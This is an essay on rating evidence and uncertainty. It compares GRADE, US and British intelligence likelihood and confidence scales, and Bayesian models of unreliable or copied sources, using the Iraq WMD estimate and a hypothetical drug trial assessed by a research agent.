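GRADE may favour randomised trials too heavily. Many important questions will never be tested in one, and trials are often too small or too short to detect rare harms. Non-randomised studies start at low by default, but there are exceptions. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, in which 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel. This is high-certainty evidence of harm even without a control group, because bowels almost never perforate by themselves in a given month. Raters can also start non-randomised studies at high if they assess bias with a detailed tool called ROBINS-I, but Schünemann and colleagues expect them to take off two levels for confounding in nearly every case. The default seems right for drugs, where confounding has misled doctors before. In fields without randomised trials, it would put most evidence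 at low or very low, so the ratings would do little to separate good studies from bad ones.

GRADE also has no step for evidence about mechanisms (how a treatment works in the body). If laboratory studies showed exactly how the drug prevents admissions, none of the three reasons for rating up would apply, though a critic could argue that the trial's result deserved more trust. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues call reasoning from mechanisms "less secure" than direct evidence from patients, and point to the misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin early in the covid-19 pandemic.

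Mechanisms can still affect a rating through indirectness. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19. Laboratory tests later showed that these antibodies neutralised the omicron variant poorly. A World Health Organization panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the antibodies, without waiting for new trials. In practice, GRADE's users give mechanisms more weight when doubting old results than when accepting new ones. This bias is sensible in medicine, where plausible treatments often fail, but it leaves raters no standard way to record how strong a mechanism is.

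Another objection is that raters may choose a rating first and then find reasons for it. CLARITY Research calls it a fundamental principle that ratings should reflect raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts". By that principle, if a rater's intuitive rating is lower than the one the rules seem to give, the rater has misapplied the rules. A reader who wrote to the BMJ in response to Guyatt and colleagues complained that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies.

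BMJ Best Practice describes GRADE as subjective and accepts that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. Written reasons at least let others check the judgement. This safeguard is weaker for an AI agent, because a language model can easily write plausible reasons for any of the four levels, including the one that suits a conclusion it has already drafted.

GRADE is also hard for an agent to apply in practice, because its ratings are meant for evidence from a systematic review, in which researchers search for every relevant study and assess them by explicit methods. An agent that has read the first few search results doesn't know what it has missed. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues mention a review of a treatment for chronic hives in which 24 of the 34 relevant trials were in Chinese. An agent that searched only in English might have rated the other ten carefully and still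 got the answer wrong. Even a perfect search can't find unreleased results, and 118 of 400 randomly chosen trials on a public registry had not released results within four years of finishing.

The Working Group's minimum requirements allow some less thorough work if raters clearly describe how they found and assessed the evidence. An agent could therefore rate the evidence it found and list its searches beside the rating, but it shouldn't present a rating of ten search results as a rating of all the known evidence. If a systematic review has been published, the agent could start from that, which would often be better than collecting trials itself.

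GRADE fits some questions poorly, however good the search. The Working Group has extended it from treatments to test accuracy, associations and the findings of qualitative research, but these all concern patterns across many cases. Agents also have to establish single facts, such as whether a company has filed for bankruptcy or whether Alice was promoted this morning. Alice's promotion has no control group, confidence interval or set of results to pool. Some of GRADE's criteria still apply, such as whether the evidence is direct and whether contrary evidence is missing, but its starting levels don't make sense here. A rater who applied them would have to treat both Alice's personnel record and a rumour in the corridor as unsystematic observations, and rate both very low.

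## Stating likelihood and confidence separately: intelligence analytic standards

GRADE has no good way to rate the evidence for a single fact, but intelligence analysts routinely deal with single facts. In September 2002 the American agencies had to judge whether Iraq had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes, and they got it badly wrong. The rules American analysts now follow for expressing uncertainty are partly a response to that failure.

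### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate states the joint view of the US intelligence agencies and usually takes three to six months to write. Senators asked for the estimate on Iraq in early September 2002, and the agencies approved and printed it on 1 October. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official involved later told Senate staff that such experts would only have been an "amen chorus".

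The agencies wrote that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s, and they found no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), found that most of the main judgements overstated the evidence or lacked support in it. The committee thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had lied to inspectors before, but criticised analysts for presenting their beliefs as fact. Most of what they knew about the weapons programmes dated from before the 1991 Gulf War.

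### Curveball

The judgement on biological weapons depended heavily on a claim that Iraq was making them in mobile facilities. Nearly all the evidence for that claim came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. The presidential WMD Commission told his story in its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq.

A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and refused to give the Americans direct access to him. It passed his statements to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Defense Department service saw itself as a conduit and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could check only whether his story was technically plausible and fit the information they already had. Under the Admiralty code, a source whom nobody had vetted should have been rated F, however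 many reports he supplied.

There were warnings about Curveball's reliability. An American official who met him in May 2000 thought Curveball had a hangover and found that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of his reporting. Images of one site showed a wall across the path he said the mobile units used, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

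The agencies' wording became firmer over the same period. In December 2000 they wrote that reporting from "a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. In the estimate that October, the agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

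Certainty had grown much more than the evidence had. Three other people had each supplied one report on mobile facilities. The Defense Department's intelligence service issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another took back his story in 2003. Readers of the estimate learned only that the judgement came from "multiple sensitive sources" and that the agencies considered the defector "credible", which apparently meant that analysts found his account technically plausible.

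The CIA used Curveball to corroborate his own reporting. When soldiers found two trailers in Iraq in 2003, he looked at photographs of them and identified parts similar to those he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004.

### Layering

The Senate committee used the term "layering" for building an assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new reporting. It accepted that analysts often need to do this, but faulted them for not carrying the uncertainty of the earlier judgements into the new assessment.

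In its main example, analysts considered the presence of one specific tanker truck a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They relied largely on this sign to judge that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. Based largely on that judgement, they concluded that Iraq had started making chemical weapons again and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons, much of it within the past year. Readers of the estimate had no way to trace this conclusion back to the truck.

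The committee put no numbers on these steps, but suppose an analyst thinks each of three steps is 70% likely if the step before it is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the analyst would need separate evidence for that. A reader who sees only the last step may take it to be 70% likely, and a research agent that builds on its own notes can make the same mistake.

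### What Directive 203 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, first issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine "tradecraft standards".

| Subject | What analysts should do |
|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
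| Uncertainty | State and explain the likelihood of a judgement and the confidence behind it |
| Assumptions | Keep information, assumptions and judgements apart, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations |
| Relevance | Address the implications for the people who will use the analysis |
| Argument | Put the main message first, reason clearly and acknowledge important contrary information |
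| Change | Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, and why |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong |
| Visuals | Use charts, maps or images where they make the message clearer |

Several of these standards would have helped in 2002. Analysts who described their sources properly would have had to disclose how much depended on Curveball. To explain the change from "could have" to "has", they would have had to cite new evidence, and there was little.

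The directive comes closest to banning layering in its rule on assumptions, which requires an analyst who reuses an old judgement to present it as a judgement and not as information. But it gives no method for adding up the uncertainty along a chain of judgements, so an analyst could label all three steps from the tanker truck correctly and still be too confident in the last. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, 2018) found in two experiments that people also have trouble applying the standards reliably.

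The accuracy standard discourages the opposite fault, excessive hedging. An agent could avoid repeating the Iraq mistake by marking every finding as uncertain, but its reports would be useless.

### The likelihood bands

American analysts who express likelihood in words must choose from two fixed sets of terms, and the directive strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a government office, has a similar scale called the Probability Yardstick, which appears in its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

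| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
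| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The American bands share endpoints, so a judgement of exactly 20% could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, including one at 50%, so a British analyst has no term for an even chance and has to choose one for a higher or lower probability. PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. But readers don't agree closely enough on what the American terms mean, according to *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*.

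An agent that reads both medical reviews and intelligence reports could easily confuse their vocabularies. In GRADE's suggested wording, "the drug likely reduces admissions" means the evidence is of moderate certainty, but under Directive 203 it means the probability that the drug reduces admissions is between 55% and 80%. An agent that copied the sentence from a medical review into an intelligence-style report would turn a rating of the evidence into a probability that nobody had estimated.

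### The confidence rating

Under Directive 203, confidence in a judgement can depend on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the subject. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example but doesn't define a set of levels.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high confidence" and "attack", or may think an attack is almost impossible. The analyst might only have meant that good evidence puts the chance at 30%.

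Under the more detailed British guidance, analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex or volatile the situation is. They also state what is causing the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Companion standards from PHIA (2025) call for analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each report, so that others can trace a judgement back to its evidence.

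A written statement of what a judgment rests on is probably more useful than a confidence rating. The 2002 estimate rated its confidence as "high" for biological weapons and "moderate" for the nuclear programme, and these ratings only made the errors more persuasive. An analyst who had to write "this rests mainly on one man we have never questioned ourselves" would have found "high" much harder to defend.

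Neither country appears to have changed its scales by late 2026. ODNI has made technical amendments to Directive 203, most recently in 2023, but they concern training and an ombudsman for complaints about analysis. In July 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still dated it January 2015. The British guidance came out in March 2025, and PHIA had listed no update by June 2026. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, has proposed new American bands, including "possible" for 30–50%.

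### Two kinds of 50%

The best argument for a separate confidence rating is that the right next step can differ even when the likelihood is the same. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times might put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, and someone who has never heard of a company might give the same figure for the chance that it will go bankrupt. More research won't help with the coin, but ten minutes with the company's accounts might settle the bankruptcy question.

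Suppose acting on a claim gains 100 if it is true and loses 100 if it is false, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the claim is 50% likely to be true, acting is also worth 0 on average, whatever the estimate is based on. Now suppose the decision-maker can first pay 10 for a study.

If the 50% already reflects all the evidence anyone could get, the study won't change the estimate and the 10 spent on it is wasted. If the 50% comes from ignorance, the study might move the estimate to 95% or 5%, with equal chances. The decision-maker would act only at 95%, when acting is worth 95 − 5 = 90. That happens half the time, so the study is worth 45 on average, or 35 after paying for it. The study is worth buying only in the second case, even though the likelihood is 50% in both.

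The Senate committee made the same point about budgets, arguing that policymakers can't decide where to send collectors if they don't know where the gaps in the evidence are. A research agent similarly has to decide whether to keep searching, ask the user or write the report.

### Whether the two are really separate

A likelihood close to 0% or 100% leaves little room for low confidence. If an analyst says that something is 99% likely, the estimate can rise by only one point and is unlikely to fall far. The present estimate must equal the average of the estimates that new evidence might lead to, weighted by their chances, or the analyst should already have changed it. An estimate of 99% can therefore have at most a 2% chance of dropping to 50%, since 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 99%.

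If *p* is the present probability estimate, the standard deviation of the next one can't exceed √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This limit is 50 percentage points when *p* is 50%, but only about 10 when *p* is 99%. A separate confidence rating is therefore much more informative near the middle of the scale, where an estimate may be very stable or very unstable, than near the ends. An analyst who writes "almost certain" and "low confidence" about the same judgement has usually picked the wrong likelihood.

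There are exceptions if low confidence just means having little evidence about the particular case. Someone who knows only a lottery ticket's odds can still be almost certain that it will lose, and inspecting the ticket won't help them predict the result.

Irwin and Mandel (2023), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that both analysts and non-experts treat probability and confidence as related. A reader who sees "likely" followed by "low confidence" may therefore conclude that the event is less likely than the analyst meant, even when the two appear in separate sentences, as the directive requires.

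Defenders of the two ratings can accept that likelihood and confidence are related. Height and weight are related too, and doctors still record both. The directive's ban on combining likelihood and confidence in a sentence is a rule about wording and doesn't depend on the two being independent.

Stating confidence separately from likelihood is useful when a decision-maker can wait or look further, as a research agent usually can, but anyone who has to decide immediately needs only the likelihood. In the spring of 2011, officials debating whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad gave estimates from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama said that he found the discussion confusing. If he could learn nothing more before deciding, he would have needed only the best single estimate, not the range.

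Part of the trouble is that "confidence" has several meanings. It can refer to the quality of the evidence, how much reasonable people disagree, or how far the estimate would move if new evidence arrived. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with 223 national security officials. The published version of their paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, reports that each conception of confidence they tested had its own effect on how officials judged high-stakes decisions. In another experiment, inexperienced forecasters could consistently tell the conceptions apart. This is compatible with Irwin and Mandel's finding, since people may distinguish ideas that someone has defined for them and still conflate "likely" and "low confidence" in an ordinary report.

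For a research agent, the most useful definition of confidence is how far the estimate would move on evidence the agent could realistically get. This bears directly on whether to keep searching. Unlike most confidence ratings, it can also be checked if the agent logs its estimates. The ratings are informative only if low-confidence estimates move further on average than high-confidence ones at similar likelihoods.

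The agent would still have to give a reason for its confidence rating. PHIA treats a judgement's susceptibility to change as part of confidence, but a judgement can be unstable because the analyst has read too little or because the situation is changing quickly. The agent should keep reading in the first case and check again later in the second.

### Grading the drug trial

Confidence can also help to set the likelihood in the first place. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes a rule for this at the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The analyst starts from the base rate, which is how often similar things have turned out to be true, and moves towards a judgement of the particular case. The higher the confidence in that judgement, the further the analyst moves. A simple version is:

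estimate = base rate + *c* × (judgement of the case − base rate)

where *c* runs from 0 for no confidence to 1 for complete confidence.

In the hypothetical drug case, the agent is assessing whether the drug reduces admissions at all. The trial's estimate favors the drug by about 1.6 standard errors. With no prior opinion and no concerns about bias, the agent would put the probability that the drug works at about 95%. But suppose only 30% of drugs tried for this purpose have worked. The agent has read only the abstract of one small trial, so it sets *c* at 0.3. The probability is then 30 + 0.3 × (95 − 30), or about 50%.

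Under Directive 203, the agent could write: "There is a roughly even chance that the drug reduces hospital admissions. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one trial of 120 patients and we have not seen the full paper." The agent could shorten this to "roughly even chance, low confidence" as a label in its notes, but using that as a sentence in a report would break the directive's rule.

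The likelihood depends heavily on *c*, which is a matter of judgement. If the agent set it at 0.6, the estimate would be 69%, and the drug's rating would change to "likely" to work. The agent should therefore record the base rate and the weight along with the result.

It should also tell the reader that the 50% already accounts for the weak evidence, which lowered the estimate from 95%. A reader who sees "low confidence" and lowers the estimate again will have discounted the same trial twice.

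## Using numerical probabilities instead of grades

The hypothetical agent's 50% estimate that the drug works depended on the weight of 0.3 it chose for its reading of the trial. Advocates of numerical probabilities would replace such weights, and the letters and levels of grading schemes, with a prior and a likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability of a claim before a report arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule combines the two to give the claim's new probability.

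Brown and Shuford made an early case for numerical probabilities at RAND, an American research institute, in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (1973). They argued that numbers are shorter and more precise than words and can be shown in charts and tables. Numbers also draw attention to events that can later be confirmed, and let others score analysts' accuracy.

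According to *From Unreliable Sources*, Irwin and David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, object that officers can interpret the verbal grade "usually reliable" in many ways. Mandel and Tetlock add that analysts may disagree about what reliability measures. Some may take it as the probability of the report if the claim is true, and others as the probability of the claim given the report. In formal epistemology, which studies rational belief mathematically, Luc Bovens, Stephan Hartmann, Ulrike Hahn and others have worked out how a report should change belief when nobody knows how reliable its source is.

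### The update rule

Let *H* be the claim and *E* the report. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim after the report:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ P(*E*)

The same rule holds for "not *H*". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(*E*), which is usually the hardest term to estimate:

P(*H* | *E*) ÷ P(not *H* | *E*) = [P(*H*) ÷ P(not *H*)] × [P(*E* | *H*) ÷ P(*E* | not *H*)]

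The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1/3. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

When a second report arrives, the agent multiplies the odds again, but by a ratio that takes the first report into account. This ratio is the probability of the second report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, given the first report in both cases. An agent that ignores the first report when estimating the ratio will count copies as new evidence.

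### A source that may be guessing

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) proposed a simple model of an unreliable source. With probability *r*, the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise, it asserts the claim with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true.

If the claim is true, the source asserts it with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, with probability (1 − *r*)*a*. Dividing the first by the second gives:

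likelihood ratio = 1 + *r* ÷ [(1 − *r*)*a*]

With *r* and *a* both at 0.5, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the ratio is 3.

| Chance the source is reliable (*r*) | Rate of assertion if unreliable (*a*) | Likelihood ratio | A 25% claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 9 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 41% |
| 0 | Any | 1 | 25% |

A source that is 50% likely to be reliable can provide stronger evidence than one that is 80% likely to be, if the first rarely makes such claims without good reason. A sponsor that would praise its drug after almost any trial has an *a* close to 1, so its praise is weaker evidence. An Admiralty letter grade does not separately record how readily a source makes claims without good reason.

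For the drug, the "source" has to be the whole process of running the trial and writing the abstract, because an honestly written abstract can still report a lucky result. Bovens and Hartmann model luck explicitly by adding a test result between the claim and the report. In their example, the test is positive with probability 3/4 if the claim is true and 1/4 if it is false. With *r* and *a* at 0.5, a positive report then raises the claim's probability from 50% to only 62.5%, compared with 75% without the extra step.

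The trial's figures allow a rough check on the ratio of 3. On the usual approximation, the result is about 3.7 times more probable if the drug's true relative risk is 0.60 than if the drug does nothing. That is the highest ratio for any effect size, so a ratio of 3 for "the drug works" is somewhat high. If 12,000 patients had shown the same percentages, chance could not plausibly explain the result, and the agent would need to worry only about how the investigators had run and reported the trial.

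### Four documents or one

Suppose the agent starts at a probability of 25%, which is odds of 1/3. This is a little below the earlier base rate of 30%, to keep the numbers round. The abstract triples the odds to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

The press release and the two news articles each have a ratio of 1, because once the abstract existed, the sponsor was going to announce it and the newspapers were going to repeat the announcement whether or not the drug works. The probability therefore stays at 50%. An agent that treated the three as independent sources, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply by 3 three more times and get odds of 1/3 × 3⁴ = 27, or a probability of 96%.

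Asking the same source to look again can provide more evidence than copying its first report. If an unreliable source guesses afresh each time, two positive reports from it have a combined likelihood ratio of 1 + *r* ÷ [(1 − *r*)*a*²]. When *r* and *a* are both 0.5, this ratio is 5, compared with 3 for a report and its copy and 9 for reports from two independent sources.

Two reports from one instrument can support a claim more than reports from two independent instruments. Bovens and Hartmann prove that this happens when 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1, where *r* is the probability that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the probability that an unreliable one reports "yes". In one of their examples, both parameters are 0.2, and two positive reports raise a 50% claim to 80% if they come from one instrument, but to 77% if they come from two. An unreliable instrument that seldom reports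 "yes" is unlikely to do so twice, so the second "yes" is good evidence that the instrument is reliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that the result depends on treating unreliable sources as random guessers. He shows that varied evidence regains its advantage if those sources are systematically biased instead. Claveau's assumption seems to fit medicine better, because a sponsor that repeats a trial with the same flawed design will probably repeat the error.

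### The threshold for acting

Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true claim and *C* the cost of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. If the claim has probability *p*, acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is positive when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

If switching patients to a useless drug does four times as much harm as switching them to a working one does good, the agent should recommend the switch only when the probability that the drug works is above 80%. At 50%, it should leave the patients on their present treatment, and at 96% it should recommend the switch, so counting the copies reverses the decision.

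With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 4, the agent that mistakenly counted the copies expects to gain about 0.8 per patient, but at the correct probability of 50%, it loses 1.5 per patient on average.

### Grades that already contain a prior

An agent that converts grades into probabilities has to know what the grades are based on. *From Unreliable Sources* treats the credibility number as a prior, but notes that the scale also counts confirmation from independent sources. Confirmation is evidence, so the grader may have already updated the probability of a report rated 1.

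Suppose an analyst gives a drug a 25% chance of working because a quarter of similar drugs do, then reads a trial's abstract and records 50%. If an agent later applies the same base rate to the recorded figure, it multiplies odds of 1 by 1/3 and returns to 25%, which cancels the evidence from the trial. For a claim that was likely to begin with, counting the prior twice makes the probability too high. A prior of 75% and a likelihood ratio of 3 give 90%, but applying the prior again gives 96%.

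The reliability letter can also contain a prior. NATO's 2003 wording bases it on how often a source's past reports were true, which depends on how common true claims were. If a quarter of drugs work and favourable abstracts have a likelihood ratio of 3, half of those abstracts will be right. Each one doubles a drug's probability of working, from 25% to 50%, though a grader might dismiss a source with that record as no better than a coin toss. Dividing the odds that a report is right (1) by the odds for drugs in general (1/3) gives the ratio of 3.

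The agent should store the prior, the likelihood ratio and the resulting probability separately. It can then add evidence later without guessing which evidence that probability already includes.

### Where the numbers come from

Even critics who accept the arithmetic can ask who supplies *r*, *a* and the prior. For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed eight analysts and ten senior Norwegian officers who use intelligence. Most found uncertainty hard to think about analytically. The researchers also found no established method in the field for getting probabilities from analysts. Building a full model is harder still. According to *BARD* (2020), Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how claims, sources and reports affect one another, have required a lot of training. *BARD* offers software and a group procedure to make them easier.

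Sometimes the numbers come from counting. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of pregnancy tests, whose makers can compare results with what later happened. An agent could do the same for conference abstracts if someone had followed up enough of them. It could divide the share of working drugs that had favourable abstracts by the share of useless drugs that did, without estimating *r* or *a*.

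Without such counts, the agent has to rely on judgement, as it would when assigning a letter grade. People's judgement can improve with training. In Mandel (2015), *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, brief teaching on how to lay out and combine information made analysts' probabilities more coherent. Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, so someone has to compare them with outcomes.

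Verbal reports are hard to score for accuracy. An American study compared ordinary intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts bet on future events. To score the reports, five other analysts had to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the results using Brier scores, the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. The market averaged 0.188, the readers' own initial forecasts 0.194, and the forecasts they inferred from the reports 0.252.

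Mandel argues that this does not show the reports were poor. The inferred forecasts closely followed the readers' own opinions, so nobody can tell how accurate the reports were. He proposed a cleaner trial in which some analysts would answer questions in the approved phrases of Directive 203 and others in numbers. His reanalysis shows that analysts who avoid numbers are hard to score, but not that numbers make analysts more accurate.

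### False precision

Another worry is that a figure such as 50% looks more exact than it is. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites a study of Canadian analysts who were reluctant to use numbers partly because they feared misleading their readers.

An agent can reply by working backwards from the decision. With a ratio of 3 and a threshold of 80%, the drug's prior would have to be above 57% to justify the switch. The agent may have no idea whether the right prior is 15% or 35%, but those priors give posteriors of 35% and 62%, both below the threshold. If it instead keeps the prior at 25% and sets *a* at 0.5, the abstract would have to be about 85% reliable. An agent that had read only the abstract of one small trial could reasonably say that the abstract was less reliable than that, without settling on an exact figure.

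When the plausible range includes the threshold, the agent's choice depends on a number it can't estimate precisely. The agent can see this from the range, but not from a grade of "probably true". It should then look for more evidence or tell the user which assumption matters.

Icard gives formal rules for updating beliefs with the ordinal grades themselves, without inventing numbers. The rules put credibility first, as studies have found that officers do. They suit a service that wants to classify messages consistently. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart its grades are, so it can't be used to judge whether a "probably true" claim is safe to act on when a mistake would do four times as much harm as success would do good.

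### Copies that nobody can identify

So far the agent has known which documents were copies. Suppose instead that it can't tell where the press release and news articles got their information, and thinks there is a 50% chance that all three copied the abstract. If they didn't, they are independent, each with *r* and *a* at 0.5.

Copies would agree with the abstract whatever the truth. Three independent sources would all agree with probability 0.75³ if the drug works and 0.25³ if it doesn't. The combined ratio is:

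(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75³) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25³) = 1.4

The three documents together raise the probability from 50% to 58%. Even if the chance of copying is only 10%, they raise it to 81%, well below the 96% the agent would reach by assuming the documents are independent.

Three matching documents make copying more likely than it was before the agent read them, because copies always agree and independent sources sometimes don't. If copying was as likely as not beforehand, simply averaging the two final probabilities, 50% and 96%, would therefore give a figure that is too high, 73%. The possibility of copying is also why finding the origin of a story can be more useful than finding another article about it.

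Dependence can also be partial. Suppose a newspaper checks stories and would print this one with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.6 if it doesn't. Its article then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, which raises the probability that the drug works from 50% to 57%, even though the journalist started from the press release. The agent needs evidence that the newspaper checked the story, because an article from a newspaper that prints most releases unread shouldn't change the probability.

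### Learning about the source from the claim

A surprising report should change the agent's beliefs about both the claim and its source. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who doubts that vaccines cause autism and sees an acquaintance say that they do. She should trust the acquaintance less, and if she trusted that person before, she should also find the claim slightly more likely.

In the Bovens and Hartmann model, the chance that the source is reliable becomes *hr* ÷ [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*], where *h* is the claim's prior. For the drug abstract, this falls from 50% to 33%, even as the drug's chance of working rises from 25% to 50%. If a second, independent source agrees, the first source's chance of being reliable returns to 50%, and a third raises it to 60%. Madsen and colleagues tested the model's prediction that trust dips and then recovers, and found that people's trust broadly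 followed this pattern. Participants also lowered their trust again when they learned that the sources shared a background.

An agent that updates from its notes can get this wrong, because notes usually record conclusions without the reports behind them. Suppose a source says that the drug works and later says that it doesn't. In this model a reliable source is always right, so the contradiction proves that the source was guessing, and the agent should return to 25%. An agent that updates on each report and keeps only its latest probabilities for the claim and the source will end at 33%, or at 31% if the reports arrive in the opposite order.

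Merdes and colleagues explain that after the first report, the probability of the claim and the reliability of the source depend on each other, and two separate probabilities don't record that link. The remedy is to keep every report and recompute both probabilities from the start. They doubt that people could do this in practice, but software can if it is designed to store the reports.

Judging sources by their agreement also gives adversaries a way to mislead an agent. *From Unreliable Sources* rejects the method as a fallacy, because agreement between sources doesn't change how reliable each one is. It adds that propagandists exploit this fallacy by flooding analysts with coherent reports that seem to confirm one another. Merdes and colleagues also conclude that neither of the two leading models solves the problem of learning whom to trust when the beliefs used to judge sources may be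 wrong. It is safer for the agent to base its trust on outcomes it can check independently.

### Sources that lie

A guesser's reports have no connection with the truth, but a liar asserts a claim because it is false. The simple model leaves liars out. To include them, let *d* be the probability that the source asserts the claim only when it is false. The ratio becomes:

[*r* + (1 − *r* − *d*)*a*] ÷ [(1 − *r* − *d*)*a* + *d*]

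With *r* and *a* still at 0.5, a 10% chance of lying (*d* = 0.1) lowers the ratio from 3 to 2.3, and a 30% chance lowers it to 1.5. If *d* is greater than *r*, the report is evidence against the claim.

Another model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, lets an agent learn that a source lies consistently. Merdes and colleagues warn that the agent may mistake an honest source for a liar and take its true reports as evidence of the opposite. Two agents with different starting opinions could then read the same report and update their beliefs in opposite directions.

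Neither version protects against a deceiver who first earns trust with true but trivial reports. An agent that estimated *r* from those reports would trust the lie that followed. It could use a lower *r* for claims the source would gain from, but the source's record doesn't show how much lower it should be. Evidence that the deceiver doesn't control is more useful than a better estimate of the deceiver's honesty.

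### When more is at stake

The 80% threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit, so it is the same for one patient as for a national programme in which every gain and loss is a million times larger. Many people would want firmer evidence for the national programme, and some philosophers think they are right.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares two patients whose doctor gives each a two in three chance of having a disease. The first patient's test results all agree, while the second's contradict one another. The standard Bayesian account requires the same treatment for both, but Hill thinks it reasonable to be more cautious with the second. He names Richard Bradley among the philosophers who have challenged the Bayesian account, and proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it can play a role in the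 decision.

Hill represents an agent's state of belief as nested sets of probabilities. The smallest set holds the agent's best estimates, and larger sets add estimates that the agent can't confidently rule out. He compares them to a scientific community with its leading scientists at the centre, surrounded by all professors and then all active researchers. A claim on which only the leaders agree deserves less confidence than one on which everyone agrees. A "cautiousness coefficient" assigns larger sets to decisions with higher stakes.

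Suppose further trials have raised the drug's probability of working to about 85%. The smallest set runs from 83% to 87%, and a larger one from 70% to 95%. One cautious rule is to act only if acting looks better than doing nothing at every probability in the relevant set. The agent would then recommend the drug for one patient who could easily switch back, since even 83% is above the threshold. It would not recommend the national programme, because at 70% the programme would lose 0.5 per patient on average.

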